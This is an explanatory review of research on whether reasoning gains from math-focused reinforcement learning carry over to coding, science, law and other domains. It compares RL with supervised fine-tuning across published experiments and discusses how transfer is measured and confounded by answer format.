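# How far reasoning gains from math-focused reinforcement learning transfer to other domains

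## What would it mean for gains in math to transfer, and how is that measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in text, then train it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation or work through hard problems. Since late 2024, much of this further training has been reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR, or just RL). The model answers problems, a program checks whether each final answer is correct, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. Gains in mathematics have been large. DeepSeek used RL alone for the further training of R1-Zero, and according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

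Few users need competition mathematics, though. Gains transfer if a model that gets better at math through RL also gets better at other tasks, such as writing code, answering chemistry questions or reading a contract. In principle, researchers can test this by training a model only on math and comparing its scores in another subject before and after. They have mostly done so with open models, whose weights anyone can download, with roughly 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and their makers disclose little about the training data, so evidence about them is indirect.

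### Why math came first

Math problems are plentiful, and many end in a single number or expression that a program can compare with the known answer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute math's popularity as a stand-in for reasoning to how clearly its answers can be checked. Automatic checking matters because RL requires so many attempts. R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step for 10,400 steps, or more than five million answers. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner observes in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that with human graders, a model gets only as many attempts as the company can pay people to mark. With automatic grading, computing power becomes the main limit.

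Reinforcement learning of this kind needs questions whose answers are easy to check, not just definite. Toner gives the example of a chemistry question about whether a certain reaction pathway will produce a certain substance. It has a definite answer, but someone has to run the experiment to find out. Proofs are also hard to check, so DeepSeek left them out of R1's RL data and kept questions with a checkable final result. As a result, "math" in this literature usually means exam and competition questions with short answers. Code can be checked too, by running tests on it, but most math problems don't need a software environment for the model to act in.

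### One step of training

The usual algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose the model receives one problem and writes four rollouts, meaning four complete answers. The first is right and the other three are wrong, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. GRPO then gives each rollout an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

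The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. (As *OR Else* (2026) notes, the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.) The update then makes every token of the correct rollout somewhat more probable and every token of the wrong ones somewhat less. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and many versions add a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model.

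Scoring each answer against the others in its group affects which problems are useful for training. With three right answers out of four, the single failure gets an advantage of −1.73 and each success gets +0.58, so an answer with the rarer result always gets the larger adjustment. With four right or four wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing, so developers filter out such problems. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) kept only prompts on which some rollouts succeeded and some failed. Which problems are useful therefore depends on the starting model, meaning the model before the training under study. It may be a raw base model or one already tuned to follow instructions or to reason.

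Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the main alternative to RL. Developers supply a written solution, now usually from a stronger model, and training raises the probability of each token in it. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that this guides the model at every token, whereas RL gives a whole rollout a single reward. But the SFT text is fixed and comes from another writer, while in RL the model learns from its own text, including failures, and that text changes as the model does. Huan and colleagues found that RL transferred better than SFT, and Hou and colleagues found that the gap depends on the SFT data.

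Most scores in these studies are pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Training that only makes occasional successes reliable can therefore raise pass@1 a good deal while barely changing pass@16.

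### Three measures of transfer

Measuring transfer requires separating in-domain tasks, which are like those in the training data, from out-of-domain tasks. The dividing line varies between papers. *DeepSeekMath* counted every benchmark as out-of-domain except the two whose questions supplied the training data, so other math tests, some of them in Chinese, were also out-of-domain. In the studies discussed here, "out-of-domain" means a subject other than math.

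Huan and colleagues proposed a transferability index. For each benchmark they take the relative gain, (score after − score before) ÷ score before, and average it over a group of benchmarks. Then:

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tasks) ÷ (average relative gain on math)

An index above zero means the non-math tasks improved on average. One index covers other reasoning tasks, such as coding, science questions and planning, and a second covers tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions.

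*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) measures transfer as the pooled change in accuracy, in percentage points, with one figure for in-domain tasks and one for out-of-domain tasks. Each figure is the number of correct answers after training minus the number before, counted across all the benchmarks in that group and divided by the total number of answers.

The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same model. Take these invented scores:

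| Test | Before | After | Change in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 20 | 40 | +20 | 100% |
| Task X | 50 | 55 | +5 | 10% |
| Task Y | 5 | 10 | +5 | 100% |

X and Y each gained 5 points, a quarter of math's 20. Their average relative gain is 55% and math's is 100%, so the index is 55, which makes more than half of the improvement seem to carry over. Nearly all of the index comes from Y, whose low starting score turns a small point gain into a large relative gain. Without Y, the index would be 10.

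In Huan and colleagues' experiment, one SFT version of a 14-billion-parameter model has an index of +741.5 on other reasoning tasks. The index is this large partly because it divides by the model's average relative gain on math, which was only about 18%, and partly because the model's score on one planning benchmark rose from 10.7 to 69.3. Recomputing the index from the published scores without that benchmark gives about −25. An index therefore needs to be read alongside the raw scores.

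Pooling has its own weakness, because large benchmarks can outweigh small ones. If scores rise by 5 points on a test with 1,900 questions and fall by 20 points on a test with 100, the pooled score still rises by 3.75 points. Hu and colleagues ran two small math competitions 16 times each to reduce noise, but in their formula the repeats also multiply the weight of those two tests by 16.

The third measure is a table with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. To fill it in, researchers train copies of one model, each on a different domain, and test every copy on all the domains. Hu and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three sets of 40,000 problems, one in math, one in code and one in "knowledge-intensive reasoning" (which includes law, medicine and finance). The table lets researchers compare gains from transfer with gains from direct training.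 A 4-point rise in coding after math training is impressive if direct training on code brings 5 points, but much less so if it brings 20. The table can also reveal gains that have little to do with math, because if a test score rises by the same amount whatever the training data, the cause is probably something all the runs had in common. Each row requires a separate training run, which is one reason to work with small models.

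### Gains that only look like transfer

All RL runs require a set answer format, such as putting the answer inside a box, so that a checking program can find the answer and mark it. R1-Zero received extra reward for following the required layout, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* gave no reward for malformed output. A raw base model hasn't had this training, so it may be able to answer a science question and still score zero because it rambles on or never states a choice in the expected form. Math training can fix this, and the science score then jumps even though the model has learned no science and reasons no better.

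In Hou and colleagues' results, most of the 36-point gain on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, looks like a repair to how the model answers. Their base model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 9.2, about what guessing would achieve, and 45.7 after RL on math. But the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same base model for comparison, gives it 48.6 before any such training. The two teams' test procedures may differ in several ways, so the scores can't be compared exactly. The same problem can make training look harmful. Several of the SFT models in Hou and colleagues' experiment scored between 1 and 4 on MMLU-Pro, far below guessing, which is hard to explain by lost knowledge alone.

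Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding models trained directly from a pretrained base model. But this has a drawback too, because the starting model for their own three runs had already learned from R1's written solutions, which cover several subjects. "Trained on math" therefore describes only the last stage of its training, and the earlier stages may have already produced some of the gains that math could otherwise have brought.

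The second confound is mixed training data, which affects nearly every public reasoning model. Of the 18 models Hu and colleagues compared, only five had RL on math alone. Math questions made up 26,000 of the roughly 146,000 prompts in R1's RL data, alongside code, science, logic puzzles and general requests. The mixed run in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) aimed for 25% math. Laboratories now train on an even wider mix of tasks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RLVR stage over about fifteen kinds of task, including math, office workflows, software engineering, search, safety, chat and questions about long documents. NVIDIA's later *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar pipeline for its larger model. If a model trained this way improves on legal questions, we can't tell from its scores whether math contributed. Finding out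 requires runs on math alone, which outside researchers can afford mainly on small models.

### Why forecasters care

Toner argued in 2025 that fast progress in the near term depended on developers finding ways to grade answers automatically in many more fields, on gains transferring from the fields they could already grade, or on both. If gains transfer widely, a company can improve performance in other fields by continuing to train on math and code. If they don't, each field needs its own problems and graders, and progress is slowest where grading is hardest. The research group Epoch AI, in *How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?* (2025), called it "highly uncertain" how well reasoning training generalizes beyond math and coding, and added that developers might also run short of suitable problems.

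Writing tasks for each field is expensive. Barber and Denain, in an article for Epoch AI based on accounts from 18 people at laboratories and at start-ups that build training tasks, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. They also cite a news report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. Spending on that scale suggests that laboratories don't expect training on math alone to be enough. One founder told them that math tasks are easy to produce but bring less improvement in other areas than other tasks do, though founders in that business have a financial interest in selling other kinds of task.

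*The Promise of Reasoning Models*, an earlier Epoch AI essay, gave a forecast that assumes little spillover. It predicted that AI would surpass the best humans at abstract problems with easily checked answers, but that reliable agents for ordinary computer work would arrive significantly later. Toner guessed at an outcome in between, where automatic grading would reach a few more fields and the resulting models would then need only small, hand-made sets of examples to do well in many others. The three measures would all miss that kind of transfer because they compare scores right after the math training and don't measure how quickly the model learns the next subject.

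## Does reinforcement learning transfer better than training on worked solutions?

When researchers have trained the same model on the same problems with each method, RL has usually transferred better than SFT. The size of the advantage depends on which model wrote the SFT solutions and how long the training lasted. Part of the advantage comes from how the models format their answers.

### New rules for the same task

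Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave the debate its slogan with the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts text and images, on two tasks, then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to write an equation that used the numbers on four cards once each and equaled 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It had to answer with compass directions during training and with "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

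In the text-only card game, RL raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT with the same amount of compute lowered it to 3.4%. In text-only navigation, RL raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. Random guessing would score above 1.3%, so the SFT model was probably still giving compass directions. RL also helped and SFT also hurt when the pictures changed instead of the rules. After training on black cards, the model's success rate on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with SFT.

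These experiments test new versions of one task, which is a much smaller step than going from math to coding or law. They also compare RL after SFT with more SFT, because Chu and colleagues gave the model a round of SFT before either method. When they skipped that round, every RL run failed because the model's long, rambling answers gave the checking program nothing to reward. RL also failed to restore the performance of a model that had already had too much SFT. Unlike in most math training, the model received feedback from the checker and could try again. In the card game under the new rule, RL added 5.99 points when the model had up to ten tries and 0.48 points when it had one.

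### From math to other subjects

Huan and colleagues first tested for transfer between subjects by auditing more than 20 public reasoning models. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models in their comparison had a negative transferability index, meaning they had become worse on average. Five of the six RL models had a positive one. The exception, DAPO-Qwen-32B, fell from 83.8 to 59.8 on IFEval, an instruction-following test. Some of the positive figures mean little. For example, the smallest RL model has an index of 104.5, mainly because its scores on two tests rose from 0.3 to 1.3 and from 1.1 to 2.1.

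On other reasoning tasks, the two methods had more similar results. Eight of the nine SFT models improved, and at 32 billion parameters the indices were almost equal, at 16.0 for OpenThinker2-32B (SFT) and 15.8 for DAPO-Qwen-32B (RL).

The models in the audit also had different starting points. Seven of the nine SFT models began as instruction-tuned models, while all six RL models began as base models, most of which had less ability to lose. OpenThinker2-7B's IFEval score fell from 80.0 to 47.7 during SFT, which looks like severe forgetting, but it finished with nearly the same score as SimpleRL-7B, which rose from 47.4 to 48.4 during RL.

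Huan and colleagues avoided this problem with a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of about 47,000 math problems. They trained one copy with RL and the other two with SFT on correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One SFT copy learned from solutions with long exploratory reasoning before the answer, and the other from short solutions without it.

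| Test | Start | RL | SFT, long solutions | SFT, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | 35.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |
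| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

RL and long-solution SFT reached similar scores in math, but only RL improved coding. The index published by Huan and colleagues doesn't show this difference. For other reasoning tasks, they report index values of 79.6 for RL and 68.6 for long-solution SFT, but recalculating both from their published scores gives about 84 and 86, which puts SFT ahead.

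Both figures depend on ACPBench, where the starting model scored 10.7, less than guessing would normally score on a multiple-choice test. All three kinds of training raised that score to between 65 and 69, so much of the gain probably came from fixing how the model answers. Without ACPBench, the recalculated index is about 15 for RL and −0.5 for long-solution SFT. On the three remaining tests, RL gained an average of 9.5 points and long-solution SFT gained 0.9. RL therefore did transfer better to other reasoning tasks in this experiment, but this result is based on only three tests, and coding accounts for most of the advantage.

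On tasks that need little reasoning, the published indices of +29.3 for RL and −41.2 for long-solution SFT match those calculated from the scores exactly. Most of the RL index comes from CoQA. Without CoQA, the indices are about +5 and −37, so RL roughly preserved these abilities and SFT did badly.

It is less clear how much of that loss was forgetting. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50, and a score of 2.3 suggests that the model seldom gave its answer in the expected form. Huan and colleagues also tested the finished Qwen3-14B, which has a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. It scored 70.7 on HaluEval and 90.5 on IFEval with thinking off, but only 5.5 and 42.9 with thinking on. Both modes use the same weights, so forgetting can't explain the difference. The SFT copies had learned to answer with worked solutions and may have lost marks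 in the same way.

The SFT model's behavior is still a fault from the user's point of view. When asked to repeat the request and then write a resignation email, the RL model did both. The SFT model deliberated about the instruction for more than 3,000 tokens, and its printed answer ends without an email.

### Does RL transfer better because it changes the model less?

Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning (RL) transfers better than training on worked solutions. They used KL divergence to measure how much training changed a model's predictions. KL divergence is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ. The RL model's divergence from the starting model was 0.084 on MATH-500, a set of math problems, and 0.019 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on short solutions,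 the figures were 0.372 and 0.283.

They also checked how highly the starting model ranked each token in text from each trained model. For one algebra puzzle that both models solved, RL changed the rank of 15 tokens and long-solution SFT changed the rank of 390, though the SFT model's answer was also much longer. Many of the 390 were words such as "wait" and "alternatively".

RL's smaller changes to the model are consistent with its smaller losses, but these measurements don't establish the cause. The SFT runs used a learning rate (the setting that scales each update) 50 times higher than the RL run's. The team also measured how far the model's internal activations moved. On tasks that need little reasoning, the results were almost the same for RL (36.9) and long-solution SFT (38.2), even though the RL model kept its scores and the SFT model's scores fell.

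### Training on worked solutions for longer

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the SFT part of the experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 math problems with long solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they too found weak transfer. The AIME score rose from 14.7 to 44.3, but coding gained only 4.7 points and IFEval lost 9.9. They then trained for eight passes, with these results, averaged over three runs:

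| | Start | 20 updates | 80 updates (one pass) | 640 updates (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 54.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 63.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 68.4 |
| Tokens per coding answer | 800 | 14,700 | 18,800 | 12,600 |

Scores outside math fell sharply at first, then recovered and passed the starting level. Ren and colleagues think the model first copied the length of the solutions and only later learned to use the reasoning in them. After 40 updates, for example, it used its whole token limit on a geometry problem without answering. After 640, it found and corrected an arithmetic error it had made on the same problem.

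Training time explains only part of the disagreement with Huan and colleagues. After one and a half passes of SFT, their model had lost 8 points in coding and 27 on IFEval. Between one and two passes, Ren and colleagues' model was already above its starting score in coding and within about six points of it on IFEval. Grading may explain some of the rest, because Ren and colleagues removed the model's thinking before marking IFEval answers, a step Huan and colleagues don't describe.

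The effect of SFT also depends on the solutions. Eight passes of SFT on the same questions, but with short human-written solutions of mixed quality, lowered the coding score from 37.5 to 20.4. SFT on long solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like Chu and colleagues' card game, raised the coding score to 43.8 and MATH-500 from 77.8 to 91.5. Ren and colleagues point out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning. This may be one reason SFT on the card game transferred so badly.

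The gains from SFT generally grew with model size up to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on the same long solutions, became slightly worse at both MATH-500 and coding. Experiments on very small models may therefore understate the benefits of SFT.

Long-solution SFT also made Qwen3-14B-Base more likely to comply with harmful requests. On a set of 300 such requests, the share that received fully harmful answers rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. When Ren and colleagues removed the exploratory reasoning from the training solutions, the share rose only to 23.3%.

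Ren and colleagues also ran RL on the same problems for the same number of updates, and SFT scored higher, with 55.1 against 44.0 in coding and 63.3 against 51.2 on GPQA-Diamond. But the RL run was weak, raising the AIME score only to 19.7, whereas Huan and colleagues' RL run reached 55.7 from the same base model. The two methods also used different amounts of compute, and Ren and colleagues don't claim a general advantage for SFT. The RL run's gains of 6.5 points in coding and 9.4 on GPQA-Diamond are fairly large given how little it improved competition math.

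### Giving SFT as many solutions as RL

Hou and colleagues argue that the usual comparison gives SFT too little data. In their RL run, the model wrote eight rollouts for each problem, while SFT typically supplies one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 math problems and averaged its scores on 12 tests outside math:

| Training | Solutions used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
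| RL | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT, solutions from Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 34.9 |
| SFT, solutions from the RL-trained model | about 15,000 | 38.7 |
| SFT, solutions from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, solutions from the RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) matched reinforcement learning (RL) when it was trained on as many solutions as RL had used. Repeating a smaller set of solutions until the compute was roughly equal gave worse results, so more compute alone was not enough.

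The final mixture's 0.6-point lead over RL is too small to show that the mixture is better. The lead is about one standard error of the difference, and Hou and colleagues did no repeat runs to measure how much scores vary between training runs. In the same comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

Almost 90% of the ten-point RL gain that SFT matched came from four of the 12 tests. These include MMLU-Pro, where most of the gain looks like the format repair described earlier, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks on which the base model scored only 10.9. On the other eight tests, RL gained an average of only 1.7 points. The comparison may therefore mostly reflect how well each training method repaired the base model's way of answering.

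The content of the large SFT sets fits this reading. About 71% of the 138,000 solutions ended in a wrong answer, yet adding the wrong ones improved the results. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions still contain correct steps. Wrong solutions may also teach the model how to lay out an answer.

Hou and colleagues' main explanation is the variety of methods in the training solutions. They had a model label the methods in each solution, which produced a list of 138, from parity arguments to generating functions. Larger sets of solutions covered more of the rare methods. A model trained without the solutions that used rare methods used those methods in 40 correct MMLU-Pro answers, compared with 108 for one trained on the full range. This shows that the training data affects which methods a model uses, but not how much of the overall gain came from the rare ones.

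A proof about a very simple one-layer model, in which each question has K correct routes to an answer, supports the idea. RL rewards every correct route equally, so the model learns to use each with a probability close to 1/K. With SFT, the model learns to use each route about as often as it appears in the training solutions. If a test question can be solved only by a route that makes up 1/K or less of those solutions, the SFT model gives the right answer at most half the time. The proof assumes that the model starts with no preference among the routes, which is unlikely to be true of a pretrained model.

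The source of the solutions may matter most to a developer choosing between the methods. SFT on Qwen3-14B's output alone reached only 36.7, even with 138,000 solutions. When the model being trained was Qwen3-8B-Base, it reached 39.7, also behind RL. The solutions that closed the gap for Qwen2.5-7B came from a copy of the same model that had already been trained with RL on the same problems, so a developer using this approach would have to run RL first.

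## Which other tasks improve after training on math, and which do not?

Coding and science scores usually rise after RL on math. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output tend to rise less, and training on those tasks directly raises them much more. Results for law, finance and medicine conflict. Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in their starting models and in how they grade answers.

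### Six domains compared

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) made the widest early comparison in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built Guru, a dataset of 92,000 checkable problems in math, code, science, logic, tables and "simulation", where the model works out a program's output or input without running it. For each domain, they trained a separate copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 problems from that domain. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-32B and saw much the same pattern.

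Math, code and science scores improved with training on other domains, while logic, simulation and table scores mostly improved only with training on their own domain. Training on other domains readily improved scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, but did less for the harder competition problems in LiveCodeBench. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had seen a lot of math, code and science in pretraining, so RL on almost anything could bring out those abilities.

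They published these results as a heatmap with colors scaled within each column, so the coldest color marks the least helpful training for that task. A cold cell can still represent a gain. If training on puzzles raises a puzzle score by 40 points, a 5-point gain from math looks like almost nothing. They also tested each model every ten steps and kept the version with the best average on the test tasks. This probably makes the gains look somewhat larger and hides losses that came later in training.

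Cheng and colleagues also trained a 32B model on all of Guru and compared it with Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which another team had trained from the same base model, mostly on math:

| Test | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (mostly math) | Guru-32B (six domains) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 47.5 | 34.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 55.7 | 50.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 22.0 | 29.3 |
| CruxEval-O (predicting program output) | 82.4 | 88.8 |
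| MultiHiertt (tables) | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| HiTab (tables) | 63.3 | 82.0 |
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | 0.5 | 45.2 |

The math-focused model did better than Guru-32B in science, even though Guru-32B had trained on science questions. On the two table tests, it trailed Guru-32B by 19 and 2.5 points. The two teams used different data and training settings, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of training on more domains.

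### Logic puzzles

A Zebra Puzzle gives clues about several people's attributes, such as their jobs and nationalities, and asks for a complete grid matching each person to their attributes. The test gives partial credit, so a random grid would earn some points. A score of 0.5 therefore suggests that Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B rarely produced a grid the checking program could read. The 45-point gap probably overstates the difference in logical ability.

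An experiment by Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, supports this reading. They trained both Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version on 10,000 math problems. The base model's Zebra score rose from 0.3 to 21.5, but the instruction-tuned model started at 31.5 and fell to 29.7. RL on code raised the base model's score more, to 31.2. Most of the base model's gain therefore probably came from fixing how it answered, which the instruction-tuned model didn't need.

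The evidence of transfer is better for Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about working out who is lying. Math training raised the base model's score from 17.9 to 26.7 and the instruction-tuned model's from 10.1 to 25.0. Training directly on these puzzles raised the scores to 94.3 and 99.1, so math training produced only about a tenth to a sixth of the gain from direct training.

### Coding

In most experiments, math training improves coding. It did so for Huan and colleagues' RL model and for the small model that Hu and colleagues trained on math. Hu and colleagues also tested public models trained on math alone, which had gained an average of 4.8 points in coding and 2.2 in math.

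In contrast, Li and colleagues found that their base model's average on two coding tests fell from 67.5 to 60.6 after math training. Its HumanEval score rose from 70.1 to 82.0, but its score on MBPP, another test of short Python programs, fell from 64.8 to 39.2. Since the two tests require similar skills, a general loss of coding ability is unlikely to explain the lower average.

The wording around each question may matter more. Li and colleagues trained a model on Knights and Knaves and tested it with three prompt templates, the standard text placed around a question. Its MBPP score was 3.0, 51.8 or 64.4, depending on the template. A 26-point fall on this test could therefore come from how the model responds to the prompt.

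Some of the losses on coding benchmarks are harder to dismiss. The instruction-tuned model lost about 5 points on HumanEval and 9 on MBPP after math training. When Li and colleagues trained the base model only on Countdown, an arithmetic game, its HumanEval score dropped to 23.8. When they trained it on both Countdown and ordinary math problems, it scored 66.5, so the narrow training data may have caused much of the drop.

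The difficulty of the math problems may also matter. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on either their full set of math problems or a harder subset. They made the subset by dropping problems that a weaker model nearly always solved and ones that looked mislabeled.

| Test | All math problems | Harder subset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
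| AMC (math) | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

Training on the harder subset of problems improved math but hurt the easier coding test, HumanEval, where the score dropped sharply after about 100 steps. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a 9.2-point difference is 15 problems. That is large enough to take seriously, but confirming it would require repeat runs. The 3-point differences on table tasks could easily be noise.

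### Law, finance and medicine

Hu and colleagues found that 18 public RL models gained an average of 2.87 points in the domains they were trained on and lost an average of 3.19 points in other domains. This is weak evidence about how math training transfers, because only five of the models were trained on math alone. Three models that each lost more than 23 points account for the whole average loss, and none of the three was trained on math alone.

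According to the published scores, the five models trained only on math gained an average of 1.9 points in math and 1.7 outside it. Nearly all of the gain outside math comes from one model, OREAL-7B. The average change outside math for the other four was close to zero.

When Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on math themselves, its pooled accuracy rose by 3.13 points on math tests and fell by 1.81 points on non-math tests. Coding improved, so the loss came from the "knowledge-intensive" group, which contains two medical tests, a legal test, a financial test and a test of checking statements against tables. The gap between math and everything else widened during training and leveled off after one pass through the data.

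But the loss may have little to do with math. When Hu and colleagues trained another copy directly on knowledge-intensive questions, its score on the same tests also fell, while its math score rose. A poor match between these tests and this small model could explain both drops. Some models also appear to lose many points on these tests because of answer format. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting model for one of the public finance models, scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test with only three possible answers.

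Hu and colleagues repeated the math run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which gained 6.47 points in math and 1.41 outside it. A user who cares about other tasks would see a gain with Llama but a loss with the Qwen model. The Qwen model had already learned from R1's solutions in several subjects, so it may have had less to gain from math training. Hu and colleagues conclude that transfer is weak for both models, emphasizing that each model's result in math was about 5 points higher than its result outside math.

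### Images and screens

The GLM-V Team (2025), in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, tested transfer in a 9-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. They trained it with RL on science, technology, engineering and math problems that include pictures or diagrams. The model improved on these problems and also got better at locating objects in images, operating software through its on-screen interface and answering general questions about images. The team does not list a similar gain in reading text and charts.

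Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had already taught the starting model the required answer format, so the gains are less likely to come from learning the format than in the experiments on raw base models. But the training problems covered more than math, and they also gave the model practice at reading images, which all the other tasks require. Training only on screen control transferred even more widely, improving results in all five areas tested.

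### Is math a good source of transfer?

Two 2026 studies put math at opposite ends when ranking training domains by how much they help other tasks. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained each copy of a small model on 1,000 problems from a single domain. The domains were Guru's six, but with a different set of science questions. Training on math raised simulation accuracy by 5.0 points, while training on tables raised it by 14.6. Across all the domains, math was among the least useful to train on.

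Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, compared transfer among math, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries in SQL. Training on math transferred best, improving all three other domains, and its 25.9-point gain in general knowledge was the largest transfer they found. Their general-knowledge set includes legal and medical questions, the fields in which Hu and colleagues had reported losses. Zhu and Kang also co-wrote that earlier study.

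| | Yang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About 1.7 or 3 billion parameters in the main experiments | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Training in each domain | 1,000 problems, used twice | 200 steps of 64 problems |
| Rollouts per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Domains besides math | Code, logic, simulation, tables, science | Programming, general knowledge, SQL |
| Published number | Gain in measured accuracy | Guaranteed minimum accuracy minus the base model's accuracy |
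| Math's rank as a source | Among the lowest of six | Highest of four |

The unusual measure in the second study doesn't explain the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues wanted a guarantee about accuracy on new problems, so they calculated a lower bound:

guaranteed accuracy = measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2m)

Here m is the number of test problems, n is the number of answers per problem, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. The study used 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each. With δ at 5%, as in its main results, the formula subtracts about 2.4 points, so the measured gain in general knowledge was about 28 points, slightly more than the published figure.

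This gain comes from a heavily compressed version of an RL-trained model. Zhu and colleagues first trained a model with RL, then taught its behavior to a copy of the base model by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. Such a small change can greatly improve how a model answers, but it has little room to store new facts about law or medicine.

Answer format probably helped math training in this comparison. The general-knowledge test accepted only an exact answer inside a box, and math was the only outside source whose training also rewarded boxed answers. Programming training rewards code that passes tests, and SQL training uses a different marker. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, math, table and simulation problems all required boxed answers, so math had no such advantage over tables.

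The amount of training also differed. If Yang and colleagues used their usual batch size, each single-domain run lasted only about 31 steps and produced about 8,000 rollouts, compared with about 102,000 for Zhu and colleagues' RL runs. Some skills may transfer only after longer training, although Hu and colleagues found that the gap between math and other tasks grew as training continued.

Yang and colleagues have a second measure, based on gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which to change a model's parameters to reduce its error, or loss, on some task. If a math update moves the parameters a small distance η along the math gradient, its effect on another task is approximately:

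new loss on tables = old loss on tables − η × (math gradient · table gradient)

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the math update also helps with tables. Yang and colleagues found that the math and code gradients pointed slightly away from those of nearly every other domain, and most of all from each other. They suggest that when a model has already been heavily trained on math and code, more of that training teaches it little that would help in other domains.

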